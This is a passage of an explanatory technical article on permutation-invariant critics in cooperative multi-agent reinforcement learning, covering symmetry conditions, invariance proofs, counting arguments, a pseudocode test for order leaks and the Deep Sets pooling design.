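# Permutation-invariant critics in multi-agent reinforcement learning

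## What does a critic do, and how does agent order get into it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment. They may be warehouse robots, traffic lights or players in a simulated football match. Each agent has a policy, also called an actor, which is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Many methods also train a critic, a network that predicts future reward, and use its predictions to help train the policies.

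A critic for a whole team needs data about every agent, usually supplied as a list of agent one's numbers, then agent two's, and so on. If the agents are interchangeable, the order of the list carries no information, but an ordinary network's prediction still depends on it. A permutation-invariant critic is built so that its prediction is the same for any order.

### The problem the agents face

The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2024) defines for n agents in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. At each time step, the environment is in a state s. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ, which usually reveals only part of the state, and chooses an action aᵢ. The agents' actions form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with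 probability T(s, a, s′) and returns one reward, r = R(s, a), to the whole team.

Cooperative navigation, a common task in this literature, fits the model well. Three agents move around a flat square containing three landmarks. The team's reward at each step depends on how far each landmark is from its closest agent, so the agents do best by spreading out to cover all three. They lose reward when they collide.

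The team tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at each of three steps gives a return of 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 2.85.

Critics estimate one of two quantities. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HALight*, a paper on traffic signal control, give the usual definitions, which in the notation above are:

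V(s) = E[ G, starting from state s ]

Q(s, a) = E[ G, starting from state s with joint action a ]

E is the average over all the randomness in the task and the policies. V is the team's expected return from a situation if everyone follows the current policies. Q is the expected return if the team takes the joint action a now and follows those policies afterwards. The advantage, Q − V, measures how much better a is than the team's usual behaviour in that situation.

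### How a critic learns

Nobody can compute these averages exactly in a task of any size, so a network learns to approximate them from recorded experience. Each record holds a situation s, the joint action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. From a record the training algorithm computes a target,

y = r + γQ⁻(s′, a′),

where a′ is the joint action that the policies would choose in s′, and Q⁻ is an older copy of the critic, which keeps the target from moving too fast. The loss is the squared gap between prediction and target, averaged over a batch of records:

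L = (Q(s, a) − y)²

The algorithm then changes the critic's weights slightly in the direction that reduces L. Suppose the critic predicts 10, the team receives a reward of 1, and the older copy predicts 12 for the next situation. With γ = 0.95, the target is 1 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.4. The loss is 2.4² = 5.76, and the update raises the prediction a little towards 12.4. The gap of 2.4 is called the temporal-difference error because it compares predictions one time step apart. A critic for V learns in the same way but doesn't take the actions as input.

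Training then uses the critic's estimates to update the policies. In the basic actor-critic scheme that Amato describes, the size of each change to an agent's policy is proportional to the Q-value of the joint action the team took, so actions that were part of good joint actions become more probable. Many methods use the advantage instead of Q because it makes the updates less noisy. In both cases, if the critic's estimates are wrong for a situation, every agent's policy can change in the wrong direction there.

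### Why the critic gets the whole team's data

Giving each agent its own critic, which receives only that agent's observation and action, causes a problem because the agent's teammates are learning too. Early in training, an agent that heads for the left-hand landmark may earn a good reward because its teammates are elsewhere. Later, a teammate has also learned to go left, and the same move from the same spot ends in a collision. From one agent's point of view, the environment has changed, even though its rules are the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

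In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) proposed giving the critic every agent's action. Given the state and all the actions, the probability of the next state does not depend on the policies that chose them. This removes the part of the shift caused by teammates' current actions. Q still changes as the policies change, because it also depends on the team's later actions.

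Lowe and colleagues also showed how poorly agents can learn when each treats its teammates' behaviour as noise. In their example, n agents each choose between two actions at random, and the team earns a reward only if they all choose the same one. The probability that a policy update from a single sample points in the right direction is proportional to 0.5ⁿ, so it is 128 times smaller with ten agents than with three.

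A centralised critic receives every agent's observation and, if it estimates a Q-value, every agent's action. It is used only during training, typically in a simulator where all this information is available. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, as the dominant one in cooperative work.

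A centralised critic does not always help. Amato points out that, under mild assumptions, centralised and per-agent critics give the same policy updates on average, and that in practice centralised critics often perform about equally well and sometimes worse, partly because the extra information makes the updates noisier. Experiments in *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for multi-agent research, compared learned values with the returns from extensive simulated play. The centralised critic was much more accurate in scenarios where a good estimate needed global information, but had little or no advantage where local observations were enough. A centralised critic is therefore worth using mainly in tasks where teammates' data matter, and there it has to make good use of a long input.

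### MADDPG: one long list

Lowe and colleagues called their method multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG. It gives each agent its own critic, so that agents with conflicting goals can each have their own reward; a fully cooperative team can manage with one. In the simplest version the critic computes

Q(o₁, …, oₙ, a₁, …, aₙ).

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) critic concatenates the agents' observations and actions into one vector, in a fixed order, and uses a fully connected network to turn that vector into a number. It is the baseline in most of the experiments on agent order.

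In the cooperative navigation task, the critic's input vector has 69 places. Farama's *Simple Spread*, the documentation for the current version of the task, lists three agents (agent_0, agent_1 and agent_2), each with an observation of 18 numbers and five possible actions, which gives 3 × (18 + 5) = 69. Agent_0's observation fills places 1 to 18, agent_1's fills 19 to 36, agent_2's fills 37 to 54, and the three actions fill the last 15. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) gives the length of MADDPG's critic input as n(o + a) for n agents with observations of length o and actions of length a. The network's first layer therefore has to grow with the number of agents.

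MADDPG worked well enough to make centralised critics popular. In one of the 2017 tasks, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks was the target. The listener reached the target 84% of the time with MADDPG, while several standard single-agent methods failed to learn the behaviour. Amato writes that few people use MADDPG itself today, but centralised critics have spread widely. MAPPO, one of the most popular current methods, uses a centralised critic that estimates V.

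### Where order enters

Every place in the MLP critic's input has weights of its own. Nothing ties the weights for agent_0's position to the weights for agent_1's position, even when the two agents are identical. A critic with two weights is enough to show the consequence. Let each of two agents have a single feature, its position on a line, and let the critic be

q = 3x₁ − x₂.

When two agents are at positions 2 and 5, the critic gives the same situation different values depending on which agent is listed first. The list (2, 5) gives q = 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, while (5, 2) gives q = 3 × 5 − 2 = 13.

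Training on one ordering can make the estimate for another less accurate. Suppose the correct value is 7 for both orderings, and the critic trains only on (2, 5), where its error is 7 − 1 = 6. A standard gradient step adds to each weight the product of the step size, the error and the input, so a step size of 0.01 changes the weights from (3, −1) to (3.12, −0.70). The estimate for (2, 5) improves from 1 to 2.74, but the estimate for (5, 2) rises from 13 to 14.2, further from the correct value. A critic with equal weights, q = x₁ + x₂, would give 7 for both orderings. An MLP critic could in principle learn such weights, but it would have to do so from data, and experience with one ordering may not help with another.

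Agent order matters even though simulators list the agents in a fixed order, because the agents move. In one episode, agent_0 is at position 2 and agent_1 is at position 5, and in another they have swapped places. If the agents are interchangeable, the team is in the same situation both times, but the critic receives a different vector.

The number of such vectors grows factorially with the number of agents: three agents have 3! = 6 orderings and ten have 10! = 3,628,800. *PIC* (Liu, Yeh and Schwing, 2019), which introduced the name "permutation invariant critic", mainly argues from this growth that an MLP critic wastes experience, because it has to learn separately that all the orderings describe one state. The factorial is an upper limit on the waste, because networks carry over some of what they learn between similar inputs, and most orderings of a large team never come up in a short training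 run.

### Invariance, equivariance and interchangeable agents

A permutation reorders the list of agents, keeping each agent's data together. Suppose one agent stays still beside a landmark while another, far away, moves towards a second landmark. Swapping their complete records leaves the scene unchanged. If only their actions are swapped, the first agent leaves its landmark and the second stands idle, so a good critic should value the scene differently.

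Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025) give the two definitions needed for this subject in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Here, σx means the list x reordered by the permutation σ.

A function f is permutation invariant if f(σx) = f(x) for every permutation σ of the entries of x. The sum is one such function, and it gives 7 for both (2, 5) and (5, 2).

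A function f with one output per agent is permutation equivariant if f(σx) = σf(x) for every permutation σ, so that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. For example, subtracting the mean turns (2, 5) into (−1.5, 1.5) and (5, 2) into (1.5, −1.5), so the agent with input 2 gets −1.5 in either position.

A critic that outputs a single value for the team should be invariant to agent order. For a Q-value, this means Q(σo, σa) = Q(o, a), where the same permutation σ reorders the agents' observations o and actions a. A network that outputs an action or a value for each agent should be equivariant, meaning that reordering the agents reorders its outputs in the same way.

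Each property is desirable only if the agents are interchangeable. Agents are homogeneous if they can trade places without changing the rewards or the dynamics of the task. Some authors use a looser definition; Amato's requires only that agents have the same sets of observations and actions. By that definition a fast and a slow footballer are homogeneous, although swapping them could well change the result of a match. The road junctions that Hu and colleagues study are not homogeneous even by the looser definition, since they differ in their lanes and signal phases.

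Homogeneous agents often share parameters, meaning that they all use one policy network. This speeds up learning because every agent's experience trains the same network, and the agents can still behave differently because they observe different things. Parameter sharing doesn't change the critic's input, however, so an MLP critic still has the same ordering problem.

### The test environments

Most experiments on invariant critics use a few simulators. The oldest is the multi-agent particle environment (MPE), the source of the cooperative navigation task. Its agents are simple discs that move, push and sometimes signal to each other on a plane. MPE began as OpenAI code, and Farama now maintains a corrected version, MPE2, and documents it in *A set of communication-oriented environments*.

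The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) specifies that each unit in an army is a separate agent with a limited field of view, and that the opponent is the game's built-in AI. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found that the best algorithms had reached near-perfect scores on SMAC. They also trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity. These did as well as normal policies on several of the 14 scenarios, so a high score on SMAC is weak evidence that a method has learned to respond to what its agents see.

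Their replacement, SMACv2, randomizes the teams and starting positions in every episode. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the benchmark and gives the odds for one five-against-five scenario, where each unit has a 0.45 probability of being a marine, 0.45 of being a marauder and 0.1 of being a medivac, which heals other units.

Google Research Football is a three-dimensional football simulator whose multi-agent tasks range from small drills to full eleven-a-side matches, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). In the basic scoring scheme a team gets +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, gave players on the same team different speeds and accuracies, and the players tire as the match goes on.

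## When should the value be the same for every ordering of the agents?

Agents are interchangeable exactly when two equations hold, one for rewards and one for transitions. The best achievable value then does not depend on the agents' order. However, a critic usually estimates the value of the agents' current policies, and that value can depend on order even when the task is symmetric.

### Two conditions on the task

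Write the state as a list with one entry per agent, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), where sᵢ holds agent i's position, velocity and whatever else belongs to it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require two things for every state s, joint action a, next state s′ and reordering σ:

R(σs, σa) = R(s, a)

T(σs, σa, σs′) = T(s, a, s′)

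Under the first condition, relabelling the agents leaves the team's reward unchanged. Under the second, relabelling them in the current state, the actions and the next state leaves the transition probability unchanged. The same σ applies to states and actions, so each agent's action moves with its state. *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2021) traces the formal treatment of such symmetries to two papers from 2001, including Zinkevich and Balch's *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes*.

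In a one-dimensional version of cooperative navigation, landmarks stand at 0 and 6, and the agents are at 2 and 5. The landmarks are 2 and 1 away from their closest agents, so the reward is −3. Agent 1 steps right and agent 2 stays, so the next state is (3, 5). Swapping the agents' labels gives the state (5, 2) and the actions (stay, step right). The reward is again −3, and the next state is (5, 3), the same result in the other order. If agent 1 is twice as fast, the original version ends in (4, 5), but the relabelled one ends in (5, 3) instead of (5, 4). The second condition then fails, although the reward formula is the same for both agents.

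A reward that all agents share does not guarantee the first condition. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) gives a one-step example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive a reward equal to agent 1's choice. Swapping their actions from (1, 0) to (0, 1) lowers the shared reward from 1 to 0.

Landmarks, balls and boxes don belong to any one agent. The state can either repeat them in every agent's entry or keep them in a separate part that stays fixed when the agents' entries are reordered. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a separate part. Either option works as long as no information about an object refers to an agent by number.

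Whether the value should be the same for every ordering can depend on small choices in the reward. In *MASkillBlender*, a method for training teams of humanoid robots, Hu, Hong and colleagues (2026) check the conditions for two robots pushing a box. Part of the reward depends on how far each robot's wrists are from a contact point on the box. They assign the contact points by distance, so two robots that trade places also trade contact points, and the reward stays the same. If robot 1 always had the left-hand point, the task would fail the first condition, unless each robot's entry included its assigned point.

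Some tasks give each agent its own reward. For these, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, require the list of rewards to be equivariant, meaning that reordering the agents reorders their rewards in the same way. The average reward is then invariant. They also require that relabelling the state relabels the observations in the same way, o(σs) = σo(s). This condition matters when policies act on what agents observe.

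### Why the best achievable value ignores order

Let Q⋆(s, a) be the expected return if the team takes joint action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, in which today's value is today's reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation:

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′)

Li and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2.1 that Q⋆ is invariant. The argument needs four steps.

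1. Define a relabelled function F(s, a) = Q⋆(σs, σa). The aim is to show that F and Q⋆ are the same function.

2. Write the Bellman equation for the relabelled pair (σs, σa). Its right-hand side has a sum over next states and a maximum over next actions. Every next state is σs′ for exactly one s′, and every joint action is σa′ for exactly one a′, so both can run over the relabelled versions without missing or repeating anything:

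F(s, a) = R(σs, σa) + γ Σₛ′ T(σs, σa, σs′) maxₐ′ Q⋆(σs′, σa′)

3. Apply the two conditions to R and T, and replace Q⋆(σs′, σa′) by its name, F(s′, a′):

F(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ F(s′, a′)

This is the original Bellman equation with F in place of Q⋆.

4. The equation has only one solution, so F = Q⋆, which means Q⋆(σs, σa) = Q⋆(s, a).

The solution is unique because of the discount factor γ. Suppose two bounded functions both solve the Bellman equation, and let d be the largest difference between them. They enter the right-hand side only through the term with γ, so the two right-hand sides differ by at most γd. Each right-hand side equals its left-hand side, so d ≤ γd, and d must be 0 because γ is below 1. The proof that Li and colleagues printed relies on this uniqueness but leaves the necessary γ out of the Bellman equation. In tasks that end after a fixed number of steps,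 backward induction from the last step proves uniqueness without discounting.

The optimal value of a state, V⋆(s) = maxₐ Q⋆(s, a), is also invariant, because relabelling the actions only changes the order of the values being maximized over. The same argument applies to other symmetries. *Reflex* (2026) uses the same fixed-point proof for mirror symmetry in robot control.

The conclusion also holds approximately when the symmetry is approximate. Suppose the transitions are exactly symmetric, but relabelling can change a reward by up to ε. Let d now be the largest change in Q⋆ under relabelling. The Bellman equation gives d ≤ ε + γd, so d ≤ ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for γ = 0.95. If the collision penalty is 0.1 larger for one agent than for the others, the values of two orderings of the same situation differ by at most 2. Asymmetric transitions add a further term to the bound. *Equivariant Multi-agent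 Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) proves a bound for approximate symmetry by induction on the number of steps.

The two conditions are sufficient for invariant values, but not necessary. Wang and Lawry construct a two-stage game in which swapping the agents changes the transition probabilities but not any policy's value, because the altered transitions lead to the same expected reward and the same distribution of observations. If R or T fails the check, the value may therefore depend on the agents' order, but it doesn't have to.

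### The value of the current policies

Q⋆ belongs to a team that already acts optimally. An actor-critic method evaluates the policies it has, and these are far from optimal for most of training. For their values to be invariant, the joint policy must be symmetric as well. With π(a | s) for the probability that the team chooses a in state s, the condition is

π(σa | σs) = π(a | s).

The proof builds the value up one step at a time. The expected reward for a single step is V₁(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a). Relabelling s rearranges the terms of this sum without changing any of them, so V₁(σs) = V₁(s). For k steps,

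Vₖ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′) ].

If Vₖ₋₁ is invariant, everything on the right-hand side is symmetric, so Vₖ is invariant. Vₖ approaches V as k grows, so V is invariant too. Because R, T and V are symmetric, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) is invariant when the agents are relabelled in s and a together.

Parameter sharing normally delivers the policy condition. If every agent uses the same rule μ, which gives the probability of an action for each observation, and the agents choose independently, the joint probability is a product:

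π(a | s) = μ(a₁ | o₁) × … × μ(aₙ | oₙ)

When all agents follow the same rule, relabelling them moves each action together with its observation, so the product of their action probabilities has the same factors in a different order. *Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers* (2022) gives this product as its standard example of a symmetric joint policy. Suppose each agent pushes with probability 0.9 when on the left and 0.2 when on the right, and otherwise waits. The probability that the left-hand agent pushes while the right-hand one waits is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, whichever agent is on the left.

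Hu and colleagues state the result for teams with a shared reward and a shared policy as Lemma 1 of *MASkillBlender*, then extend it to the policy update. Their training method reuses records collected by a slightly older policy, so each record contributes a product of three factors to the update: the ratio of the action's probability under the new and the old policy, the advantage, and the gradient of the log-probability. Relabelling the agents changes neither probability, so the ratio stays the same. The advantage is Q − V, and both terms are invariant. The log-probabilities of the original and relabelled records are equal for every setting of the network's weights, so their gradients are equal too. A record and its relabelled copy therefore give exactly the same policy gradient (Theorem 2).

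This makes it safe to train on reordered copies. It also means that the copies don't directly change a shared policy's gradient, since averaging a gradient with duplicates of itself returns the same gradient. Any benefit must come through the critic. In *MASkillBlender* the critic is an MLP, and training on the copies fits it to the same return for every ordering of the agents.

Li and colleagues also claim in Proposition 2.1 that some optimal policy is symmetric, which makes symmetric policies a reasonable class to search. In the proof, the policy picks the joint action with the highest Q⋆, so the argument needs more care when several joint actions tie. A deterministic symmetric policy can break some ties, but it can't choose between (push, wait) and (wait, push) when the two agents have identical records.

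### When two agents follow different policies

A small example shows why the policy condition matters. Two agents stand side by side, and each can push or wait. The episode lasts one step, and the team earns 1 if the agent on the left pushes and 0 otherwise. Swapping the agents along with their actions never changes the reward, so the task is symmetric. But if agent 1 always pushes and agent 2 never does, the value is 1 when agent 1 is on the left and 0 when agent 2 is.

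| Arrangement (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent on the left | Value under these policies | Best achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (left, right) | Agent 1, which pushes | 1 | 1 |
| (right, left) | Agent 2, which waits | 0 | 1 |

An invariant critic for V must give both arrangements the same value. If they are equally common in the data, predicting 0.5 minimizes the squared loss, and the critic is off by 0.5 every time. More data does not remove this error. An MLP critic can learn both values exactly because it can treat the two positions in the list differently.

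A critic for Q avoids this problem in the one-step version, because its inputs include the actions and no later decisions remain. With a second step, it fails too. Suppose the agents keep their places and act twice, with γ = 0.95, and that in the first step the left-hand agent pushes and the other waits. If agent 1 is on the left, it will push again, so the value is 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95. If agent 2 is on the left, its first push is a departure from its usual behaviour and it will wait in the second step, so the value is 1.

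The harm from this error depends on how the algorithm uses the critic. If training only subtracts V from complete observed returns as a baseline, an inaccurate V makes the updates noisier but does not bias them. The error can bias the updates when the algorithm also uses V to estimate future rewards, as in the temporal-difference target.

Symmetry of the task does guarantee something for unequal policies, but the statement has to relabel the policies too. Write σπ for the joint policy in which the agents' rules move along with the agents. Wang and Lawry's definition of a symmetry, and a lemma in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* for its own class of symmetric problems, then come down to the same equation:

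V for σπ, at σs = V for π, at s

In the example, relabelling the policies makes agent 2 the one that always pushes, and the arrangement (right, left) is then worth 1, as it should be. If π and σπ are the same joint policy, the equation reduces to ordinary invariance. Wang and Lawry point out that the converse fails, because two agents can follow different policies and still produce invariant values, for instance when the reward doesn't depend on what they do.

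Separate policy networks break the condition from the first training step because they start from different random weights. A shared network can also break it if the agent's number is added to its observation, since one network then contains several policies. Many implementations do this so that agents can specialise. Unequal exploration also makes the data asymmetric, even when the agents' networks are identical. For example, agent 1 might pick a random action 30% of the time and agent 2 only 5%.

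The usual fix is to add an identity tag to each agent's record. The critic can still ignore the order of the records, but it can now give different values to "agent 1 on the left, agent 2 on the right" and "agent 2 on the left, agent 1 on the right", because the tags make them different collections of records. However, tagged agents are no longer interchangeable as inputs, so the critic has as many situations to learn as one that depends on the order.

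### One value for the team, or one for each agent

When the list of agents is reordered, individual values must be reordered in the same way, unlike a team value, which stays the same. For example, if three agents are at positions 1, 4 and 9, and each is scored by the distance to its nearest teammate, the scores are (3, 3, 5). Listing the agents as (9, 4, 1) changes the scores to (5, 3, 3), but the team total is still 11.

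An individual value therefore depends on which record comes first, because that record belongs to the agent being evaluated, but not on the order of the others. If the agents at 4 and 9 trade places in the list, the agent at 1 still scores 3. So a critic for agent i needs agent i's own data as a separate input but can treat the remaining agents as an unordered group. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same structure from the axioms of the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It turns one of these axioms, Symmetry, into a constraint on how individual values may respond to relabelling.

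Li and colleagues show in Proposition 2.2 that when agents share a policy, each agent's value depends only on its own state and the empirical distribution of the other agents' states, meaning the fraction of them in each possible state. This is because two lists with the same number of agents in each state are reorderings of each other, so an invariant function must give them the same value. For example, if an agent has three teammates, knowing that two thirds are on the left and one third on the right is enough to determine their effect on its value. The fractions are sufficient here because the team size is known. Six teammates, four on the left and two on the right, give the same fractions, so a critic for teams of several sizes would also need the number of agents.

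### How many situations the symmetry merges

The saving is often put at the full factor of n!, but the exact figure can be much smaller. Suppose each agent's record can take k different values. For a V critic, k is the number of possible states of one agent. For a Q critic it is the number of state–action pairs, so 20 states and five actions give k = 100. There are kⁿ ordered lists. An unordered list is fixed by how many agents have each value, and the number of ways to distribute n agents over k values is

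C(k + n − 1, n) = (k + n − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!).

This count comes from representing the agents as n stars in a row, with k − 1 bars dividing them into k groups. Each choice of which of the k + n − 1 places hold stars gives one distribution. If three agents are each on the left or the right, there are eight ordered lists but only four unordered ones, with zero, one, two or three agents on the left.

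| Values per agent (k) | Agents (n) | Ordered lists | Unordered lists | Reduction factor | n! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 167,167,000 | 5.98 | 6 |
| 100 | 5 | 10,000,000,000 | 91,962,520 | 108.7 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 92,378 | 108,251 | 3,628,800 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 93.1 | 3,628,800 |

The factor n! is right only for lists in which all the entries differ, because swapping two identical records produces no new list. With 100 possible values per agent and five agents, about 90% of the ordered lists have no repeats, so the reduction is close to 120. With two possible values and ten agents, every list has repeats, and dividing the 1,024 ordered lists by 10! would give a count of less than 0.001. Park, Seong and Ko (2025), who present *SPECTra*, a method for teams of varying size, call n! the worst case. For continuous positions, exact ties have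 probability zero, so the factor n! is correct.

Li and colleagues count the same thing in Proposition 3.1, by a different route. For each j, they choose which j of the possible states hold at least one agent, then divide the agents among those j states so that none is empty:

Σⱼ C(n − 1, j − 1) × C(k, j)

For two states and ten agents, this is 2 + 9 = 11, as before. They multiply the sum by the number of choices for the agent's own state and action, which doesn't affect how it grows with team size. When there are more agents than states, they bound the growth by nᵏ, compared with exponential growth for an ordinary critic. This bound is slightly loose, since the exact count grows as nᵏ⁻¹. With two states, the exact count is n + 1.

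The number of distinct situations grows polynomially with team size when agents outnumber the states each can be in, as when thousands of vehicles are spread over a few dozen zones. In cooperative navigation, a handful of agents have continuous positions and velocities, so the number of states per agent, k, is far larger than the number of agents, n. The count there still grows roughly as kⁿ/n!. In the 100-value example, nearly 92 million situations remain even when the order of the agents is ignored, so the critic still has to generalise between similar ones.

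### What has to move with each agent

All of these results assume a complete relabelling. In code, an agent's data sit in several arrays, and it is easy to reorder some of them and forget the rest. Park and colleagues warn that an invariant architecture is not enough, because the structure of the observations and actions must also be compatible with invariance.

Actions are the simplest case, since they only need to be reordered along with their agents' states. The same is true of assigned goals, masks of available actions, and flags for agents that have left the game.

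Relabelling the agents must also account for any recurrent memory, which is less obvious. Under partial observability, agents often have recurrent policy networks, which carry a summary of past observations from step to step. Two agents in identical positions may then act differently because their memories differ. Wang and Lawry therefore define values for the state together with every agent's history of actions and observations, and their relabelling moves each history with its agent. If the critic receives the policies' memory vectors, these must move with their agents too.

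An identity tag doesn't make the critic depend on the agents' order if the tag stays with the same agent when the list is reordered. But if the critic's own code assigns tags by position, so that whichever record comes second gets the same tag, the value can depend on the order again.

Observations often contain a list of teammates. In cooperative navigation, four of the 18 numbers in each observation are the relative positions of the two other agents, in index order. If agents 1, 2 and 3 are at positions 0, 2 and 5 on a line, agent 1 observes its teammates at distances (2, 5). If agents 2 and 3 trade places, agent 1's situation is the same, but its observation becomes (5, 2). A critic that pools the three observation vectors ignores the order of the vectors but still responds to the order of the teammates within each one. Chen and colleagues give this task as an example that meets their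 observation condition. It does with two agents, but with three or more it does so only if the list of teammates inside each observation is unordered, and the simulator returns an ordered vector.

Some actions name a teammate, such as "pass to player 3" or "heal unit 2". If player 3 moves to the first place in the list, the action has to become "pass to player 1". Park and colleagues separate actions that affect the agent itself, such as moving, from actions aimed at another entity, and compute the value of each targeted action from the target's own data. An attack on an opponent has to be renumbered only when the list of opponents is reordered.

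### A test for order leaks

The following test completely relabels the agents in a batch of records and measures how much the critic's output changes. After relabeling, position i holds the agent that was at position p[i].

```
function relabel(batch, p):
    inv = inverse of p
    for each array x with one row per agent:
        # observations, actions, memory, goals, tags, masks
        x_new[i] = x[p[i]]
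    for each array N with one entry per pair of agents:
        # neighbour data, distances, graph connections
        N_new[i, j] = N[p[i], p[j]]
    for each action that names teammate t:
        t_new = inv[t]
    return the new batch

function order_gap(critic, batch, trials):
    switch off dropout and other random layers
    base = critic(batch)
    gap = 0
    repeat trials times:
        p = random reordering of 1..n
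        out = critic(relabel(batch, p))
        gap = max(gap, largest |out - base|)
    return gap
```

The array N holds the teammate lists from the observations, where N[i, j] is what agent i observes about agent j. If the critic outputs one value per agent, out[i] is compared with base[p[i]].

An invariant architecture is invariant for any weights, so the test works on an untrained network and takes seconds. The records in the batch should differ from agent to agent, because swapping identical records can't change the output. Even an invariant critic may show a small gap between orderings, because computers round after each addition, and summing the same numbers in another order can change the last digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of around a millionth of the output's size is normal. A critic that depends on the order usually shows a far larger gap. For example, the two-weight critic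 q = 3x₁ − x₂ has a gap of 12 between (2, 5) and (5, 2).

| Leak | How it appears in the test |
|---|---|
| A joined-up global state vector enters the critic beside the pooled agent data | A gap for almost every reordering |
| The critic adds a place number or a learned code for each place in the list | A gap that disappears when that input is set to zero |
| A recurrent layer processes the agents one after another | A gap that often depends on which agent comes last |
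| Teammate lists stay in index order inside the observations | A gap only if the test also reorders the inner lists |
| Code reorders the rows of a neighbour matrix but not its columns | A gap that disappears when every agent is connected to every other |
| Actions that name a teammate keep the old number | A gap only in records that contain such actions |
| A mixing network has separate weights for each agent's place | Individual values pass, and the team value fails |

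A mixing network combines the agents' individual Q-values into one team value, and it can make that value depend on the agents' order even when the agents' own networks are permutation-invariant. Park and colleagues observe that this happens with a standard mixing network, whose weights come from ordinary MLPs. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its own mixing network is invariant under three conditions. Two concern the pooling steps, and the third requires that the additional per-agent inputs that condition the mixing be reordered along with the agents. If those inputs stay in a fixed order, the team value still depends on the agents' order, even with a correct architecture.

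A second check tests for the opposite fault by reordering the actions while leaving the observations in place. The critic's output should usually change. A critic that sums the observations in one branch and the actions in another passes the first check but fails this one, because the separate sums discard which agent took which action.

Neither check tests the task or the policies, so the critic that is wrong by 0.5 in the left–right example would pass both. Testing the conditions on R and T requires running the simulator from state s with action a and from σs with σa, then comparing the rewards and the relabelled next states. If the simulator has random events, the comparison has to use averages over many runs, because the agents may draw their random numbers in list order. Testing the policies requires comparing π(a | s) with π(σa | σs) on recorded data, with exploration switched on and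 identity inputs included, as in training.

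## How do pooling and graph networks make a critic ignore order?

The simplest way to build an invariant critic is to add the agents' data together instead of concatenating it, since a sum is the same in any order. Adding the raw data would lose too much information, so the critic first passes each agent's data through a shared network and then adds the results. Graph networks also let each agent's result depend on its teammates before the critic combines the results.

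### Encode, add, decode

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, gave this design its standard form:

f(X) = ρ( φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ) )

Here xᵢ is agent i's record. The encoder φ (phi) is a network that turns one record into a vector, called a code, and every agent uses the same φ. A second network, ρ (rho), turns the sum of the codes into the critic's output. Listing the agents in another order changes only the order of the additions, so the sum and the output stay the same. ρ can be any network, because its input doesn't depend on the order of the agents.

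For a Q critic, each xᵢ contains the agent's observation and action. Landmarks and other shared objects can be extra inputs to φ or ρ.

The choice of φ determines how much information survives the addition. Two agents at positions 1 and 4 have the same sum as two agents at 2 and 3, so a critic that adds raw positions can't tell the two teams apart. If φ(x) = (x, x²), the summed codes are (5, 17) for {1, 4} and (5, 13) for {2, 3}. (Curly brackets mark a collection without an order, in which repeats count.)

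These two sums are enough to recover both positions. The product of the positions is half the difference between the squared sum and the sum of squares, which is (25 − 17)/2 = 4 for the first team. The two numbers that add to 5 and multiply to 4 are the solutions of t² − 5t + 4 = 0, which are 1 and 4. For the second team, the product is 6 and the solutions are 2 and 3. So ρ could recover a team's positions from its code and then compute anything that doesn't depend on which agent stands where.

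### What the universality theorem covers

Zaheer and colleagues proved that every permutation-invariant function can be written in this form, as ρ(Σφ(xᵢ)) for some φ and ρ. They gave one proof for records from a countable collection (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and another for continuous values.

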